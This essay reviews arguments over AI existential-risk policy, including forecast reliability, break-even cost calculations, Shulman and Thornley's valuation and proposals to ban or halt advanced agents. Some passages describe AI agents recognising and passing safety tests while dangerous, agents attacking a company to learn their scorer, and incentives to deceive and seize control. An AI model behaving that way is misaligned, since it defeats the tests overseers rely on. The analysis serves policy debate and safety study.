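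Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to using the forecasts at all. They say there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. One is to count how often similar things have happened, as car insurers do, but nothing like human extinction from AI has happened before. Another is to calculate from a theory, as researchers partly do for asteroid impacts, but no comparable theory covers technological progress and how governments respond to it. The third is to rely on somebody's judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. A quarter said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less.

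A good forecasting record isn't much help in judging estimates of very small risks either. Suppose one forecaster knows the exact probability of every event, and another knows them too but never gives any event less than 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under a common scoring rule, we would need around a hundred million forecasts from each to be reasonably sure of seeing the first score better. So we can't use someone's record of predicting elections to judge whether their estimate of 1% should have been one in a million.

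They also argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants to restrict AI has to justify the numbers behind the restriction. They would accept policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. But they reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase existential risk.

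One of their readers replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. This is a good answer to their last claim, but it doesn't answer the political argument. A government that forbids a company to release a model should give the company a reason, and "nobody knows how large the risk is" is a weak one. The government needs much less justification for paying some researchers to study the problem.

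### People whom algorithms already harm

Other critics think the question distracts from more urgent ones. When Motherboard covered Cohen and Hutter's paper in 2022, it interviewed Khadijah Abdurahman, who directs the We Be Imagining project at Columbia University. She said she was not worried about extinction by a superintelligent AI, because "that seems like a fear of God". She had written about how child welfare agencies use algorithms to justify more surveillance of Black families.

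Cohen told Motherboard that his argument might make us more suspicious of the agents we use today, and that people could reach the same conclusion without his paper. Some measures would serve both concerns. A rule requiring agencies to test an automated system before relying on it, and to be able to turn it off, would help a family that the system has wrongly flagged, whatever happens with superintelligence. But the two concerns can also compete for the same money and legislative time, and then someone has to compare them. Abdurahman is right that the harms she describes are certain and present, which gives them an advantage in that comparison, but their certainty doesn't tell us how large the other risk is.

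Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* goes further and calls the warnings "politics masked as predictions". It notes that some of the loudest warnings come from people building the systems they warn about, such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk. It also says that talk of superintelligence turns immediate questions about corporate accountability and workers' jobs into abstract ones. An executive's interests are a reason to discount the executive's testimony, but not an argument whose steps anyone can check. The arguments from reward and power also came mostly from academics and small research institutes.

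### A break-even sum

Suppose a measure costs $100 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion. If the chance of the catastrophe is p, the measure saves p × 0.5 × $100 trillion on average, which is more than it costs if p is above 0.2%. Someone who is 99% sure that the catastrophe won't happen should therefore still want the measure.

In a comment on Gary Marcus's newsletter, a doctoral researcher who models AI risk recommends starting with thresholds like this. He says the probability of catastrophe matters only because it affects particular decisions. If a reasonable person could believe either 1% or 20%, and the measure is worth taking at both, we don't need to settle which is right.

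The 0.2% figure holds only if the measure would halve the risk. The table below shows the most a measure could cost and still pay for itself if it halves the chance of a $100 trillion loss, or if it reduces that chance by only a hundredth.

| Chance of the loss without the measure | Worth paying to halve it | Worth paying to cut it by a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $5 billion | $100 million |
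| 0.2% | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| 1% | $500 billion | $10 billion |
| 10% | $5 trillion | $100 billion |
| 50% | $25 trillion | $500 billion |

A $100 billion measure that cuts the risk by a hundredth needs a 10% chance of catastrophe to break even, and a measure that increases the risk never breaks even. So two people could agree about how dangerous AI is but disagree about a law because they expect different effects from it.

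Those effects are hard to estimate. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that for climate change, we can describe what would happen if nobody tried to reduce emissions. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable anyway, to make products people will buy. We therefore can't easily tell how much of any reduction in risk would be due to a law.

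### Counting only people alive today

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley do a calculation of this kind using figures the United States government already applies to road safety and pollution. They consider a ten-year programme to reduce the risks of nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion. They assume it would cut the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

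They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Since the world has fewer than 9 billion, each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in it. For a population of 330 million, the programme would save about

330,000,000 × 0.001 × 5/9 ≈ 183,000

American lives on average. (Shulman and Thornley round along the way and get 181,500.)

Government agencies put a price on preventing a death by finding out what people will pay for a little more safety. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one death on average. At that figure, the lowest the Department of Transportation uses, the lives saved are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then suppose that all the benefits come at the end of the decade and discount them by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion, still more than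 the programme costs. Under assumptions they consider more realistic, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave future generations out of the calculation, because they want a case for prevention that voters could accept whether or not they care about people who might live in a million years. About 80% of the years of life that prevention would save belong to Americans already alive.

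The weakest number is the 0.1 percentage points. To defend it, they ask us to imagine a huge collection of worlds that differ in the ways we are unsure about, and say the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this "a low bar", and it may be, but Narayanan and Kapoor object to this kind of judgement. The programme would still break even if the figure were about 0.06 percentage points.

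The result also gives less support to AI regulation than it may seem to. Most of the money would go to defences against pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley allow at most about $10 billion for AI, mainly for research into safety and governance. At their valuation, $10 billion is well spent if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000, which a decade of research could plausibly do. A ban on some kinds of AI might reduce the risk by more, but it could also cost far more than $10 billion, and Shulman and Thornley don't estimate either figure. They warn that very cautious regulation might deprive people of technologies that would improve and lengthen their lives.

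### Whether any fear would pass the same test

One worry is that this reasoning could justify spending money on anything frightening enough. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs any inconvenience in this life. If extinction counts as an unimaginably large loss because it prevents all the lives that might follow, any probability above zero makes preventing it everyone's top priority.

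Shulman and Thornley agree that this version goes too far. Following it would require governments to pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly risky research, build self-sufficient colonies underground, and cut pensions and medical care to fund them. No democracy would keep such a policy for long. Their own calculation avoids the problem because the stakes are finite. If removing 0.1 percentage points of risk is worth $646 billion, removing a one in a billion risk is worth about $646,000, which is too little to build such a colony.

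A precaution also has to work. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how we would react if they predicted an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years. We would want to see their evidence, but we would also struggle to think of anything that would halve the danger. Speculative fears can also cancel out. One person may fear that AI will kill us, and another may reply that without AI we might fail to stop a future plague that would. If there is no evidence for either story, neither gives us a reason to speed up or slow down AI development.

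There is some evidence about AI, including the agents that attacked another company to find out how their scorer worked. That is enough to distinguish the AI risk from the aliens, but not enough to estimate its probability. The 0.2% threshold is easy to reach. A person who thinks there is a 5% chance that Carlsmith's original estimate of about 5% is right, and that otherwise there is no risk, has an overall probability of 0.25%. Critics can reasonably complain that almost any danger a few thoughtful people believe in will pass a test this easy. But the same person would approve a $100 billion measure only if it would halve the risk, and nobody has shown that kind of effect for most proposals.

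### Building what nobody can test

Cohen's recommendations became stricter over time. In 2022, he and Hutter wrote in The Conversation that we "might want to hold off" on making reinforcement learning agents too flexible and effective. The version in The Decoder ends with the hope that the few groups trying to build very advanced agents could be persuaded to do something safer. It also says that armies could not expect to use such an agent as a weapon, because a weapon's owner has to be able to direct it.

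By April 2024 Cohen had turned from persuasion to calling for regulation. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), which he published in *Science* with Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell, proposes that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. A summary from his research centre, CHAI, also titled *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), describes these agents as advanced systems that can think and act strategically over long periods.

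Their reason is that tests probably wouldn't reveal the danger. To find out whether an agent would escape human control, we have to give it what looks like a chance to do so. If the chance is real, the test itself could be the disaster, and if it is fake, a capable agent may notice and behave well.

Suppose 10% of a certain type of agent would take control if they could, and every safe agent passes the test. If only 5% of the dangerous agents pass, an agent that passes has about a 0.6% chance of being dangerous. If the dangerous ones usually recognise the test and 95% of them pass, the chance is about 9.5%, so a perfect score gives the regulator almost no evidence that an agent is safe.

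Narayanan and Kapoor want anyone who would restrict AI to show that the risk is high. Cohen and colleagues reverse that burden of proof and would stop the developer from building the agent because nobody can show that the risk is low.

But the step from "we can't test it" to "don't build it" requires some view about probability. If there were only a one in ten million chance that such an agent would want control, the regulator might sensibly allow it untested. The proposal depends on the chance being substantial, which it supports with the claim that long-term planners in general have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control. As Thorstad's bank example shows, an agent can have an incentive to do something without being motivated to do it, and it remains uncertain how often training would produce agents that act on this incentive.

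Tests have also revealed more than one might have expected. METR and OpenAI caught GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving because it did so fairly openly. This doesn't refute the proposal, which concerns more capable agents that might be better at hiding misbehavior, but it suggests that regulators could learn something from weaker systems before they have to decide about stronger ones. They would need to, because the law would have to define "sufficiently capable", and nobody could find that limit by building agents beyond it.

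*Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) recommends, as a precaution, building a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts what happens in the world without pursuing goals of its own. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader liked the idea but doubted that it gave any assurance of safety or any fundamental advantage. Someone defending the paper's distinction between AI that predicts and AI that pursues goals replied that training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent when it rewards outcomes in the world, especially distant ones that the system can influence in many ways.

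The reply is plausible, but it amounts only to the claim that one kind of system is *less* likely to be dangerous. A reduction in risk is enough for a cost-benefit calculation, but it would not satisfy a regulator who demanded proof of safety before allowing anyone to build anything, because people could put a Scientist AI inside software that acts on its predictions. A precautionary rule strict enough to forbid every long-term planner might therefore also forbid Scientist AI.

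### Stopping altogether

Yudkowsky and Soares take the most drastic position in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want the world to stop developing superintelligence because they think no warning or partial safeguard would be enough. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a critical reassessment of the book and of the scenario *AI 2027*, El Louadi (2025) reads both as claiming that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within ten years. But the book's title is conditional and gives no date, so someone could accept it and still think that nobody will build superintelligence for a century.

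For people who accept the conditional, the break-even sum becomes very large. If the loss is nearly certain, halving the risk is worth nearly $50 trillion, about 500 times as much as at 0.2%. Whether catastrophe is likely or merely possible therefore affects which precautions are justified. A 1% chance can justify a large research programme, but it would take a much higher chance to justify giving up a technology that might cure diseases and make most people richer.

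A halt also reduces risk only if it is adopted. Suppose a complete halt would remove 90% of the risk but has a 5% chance of being adopted, while a modest law would remove 20% and has a 50% chance. Campaigning for the halt would then reduce the risk by 4.5% on average, and campaigning for the law would reduce it by 10%.

Soares would object to the 20%. He expects dangerous abilities to arrive suddenly, and a law that relies on inspectors noticing trouble can't stop a system that takes control before they notice. If the modest law is useless against sudden takeovers, campaigning for the halt is better once such takeovers make up more than about 55% of the risk. The case for demanding only a halt therefore depends on the speed of the danger as well as its probability, and the theorems about goals don't address speed. People can campaign for both, but a legislator who thinks the halt absurd may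 stop listening to the rest.

Some developers may also ignore calls for caution. Shulman and Thornley note that competing companies and countries may cut corners in a race, and that the developers who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to go ahead. If one careful company stops, the others may carry on with less care, which could even increase the risk. This is a reason to doubt that voluntary restraint would help, but it is also the best argument for a rule that binds everyone, if governments could enforce one.

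### Asking for receipts

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before 2030 or so. He said that neither company was acting responsibly. The post drew more than 150 million views within two days, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, a commentary in Fortune (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic's head of alignment agreed with Coxon about what developers believe, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%.

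Forlini takes the danger seriously but complains that Coxon offered no proof and no remedy. He published no emails or other records showing that managers had ignored a warning, named no project to shut down and suggested no law. He mainly asked other researchers to consider whether to continue the work or call for different conditions. Forlini quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who feared that vague alarm would lead to "terrible policy".

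The records Forlini wanted would show whether a company had been negligent, not whether advanced AI is dangerous. A laboratory could follow all its procedures and still build something it couldn't control, if the procedures were inadequate, and it could also be reckless with a harmless product. Coxon's silence about particular failures is therefore weak evidence about the danger, although it makes his accusation against the companies hard to assess.

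Her complaint about remedies is stronger. Someone who believed the whole post would learn that the risk was real and that insiders thought it fairly high, but not whether any given law would reduce it. A 10% chance of catastrophe is a reason to consider many measures, but not a reason to prefer one over another.

The suspicion about motives raised in Noema is also harder to apply to Coxon, because he resigned. Forlini reports that he gave up his Anthropic shares before the company was due to sell stock to the public, so he had little to gain financially from making its product sound powerful. He could still be sincere and wrong, and his former colleague's agreement doesn't prove him right, since that colleague's estimate is still one person's judgement.

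### How much of this depends on the theorems

Most of the people in these disputes don't rely on the formal arguments. Coxon appealed to what his colleagues believe. Shulman and Thornley mention an informal version of instrumental convergence, but they take their probabilities from published estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of reasoning from theory is an estimate of how much computing power would match a human brain, and they say it doesn't even address loss of control.

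One proposal that does cite a theorem overstates what the theorem shows. *Position* (2025), which argues for regulating AI agents based on the sequences of actions they carry out on their own, cites Turner and colleagues for its claim that advanced agents can gain control of their environment because "seizing control is often the optimal strategy for achieving their goals". But the theorem counts possible reward functions, and we can't infer from that count how often a trained agent's goal would make seizing control optimal.

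The proposal in *Science* depends more heavily on formal work, because it extends the argument about reward to every capable long-term planner and relies on it to justify which systems to forbid. If that argument failed, Cohen and his co-authors would need another reason to single out long-term planners. Shulman and Thornley would have to change little, since the $10 billion they propose for AI would be worth spending even if the risk were far too small to call likely.
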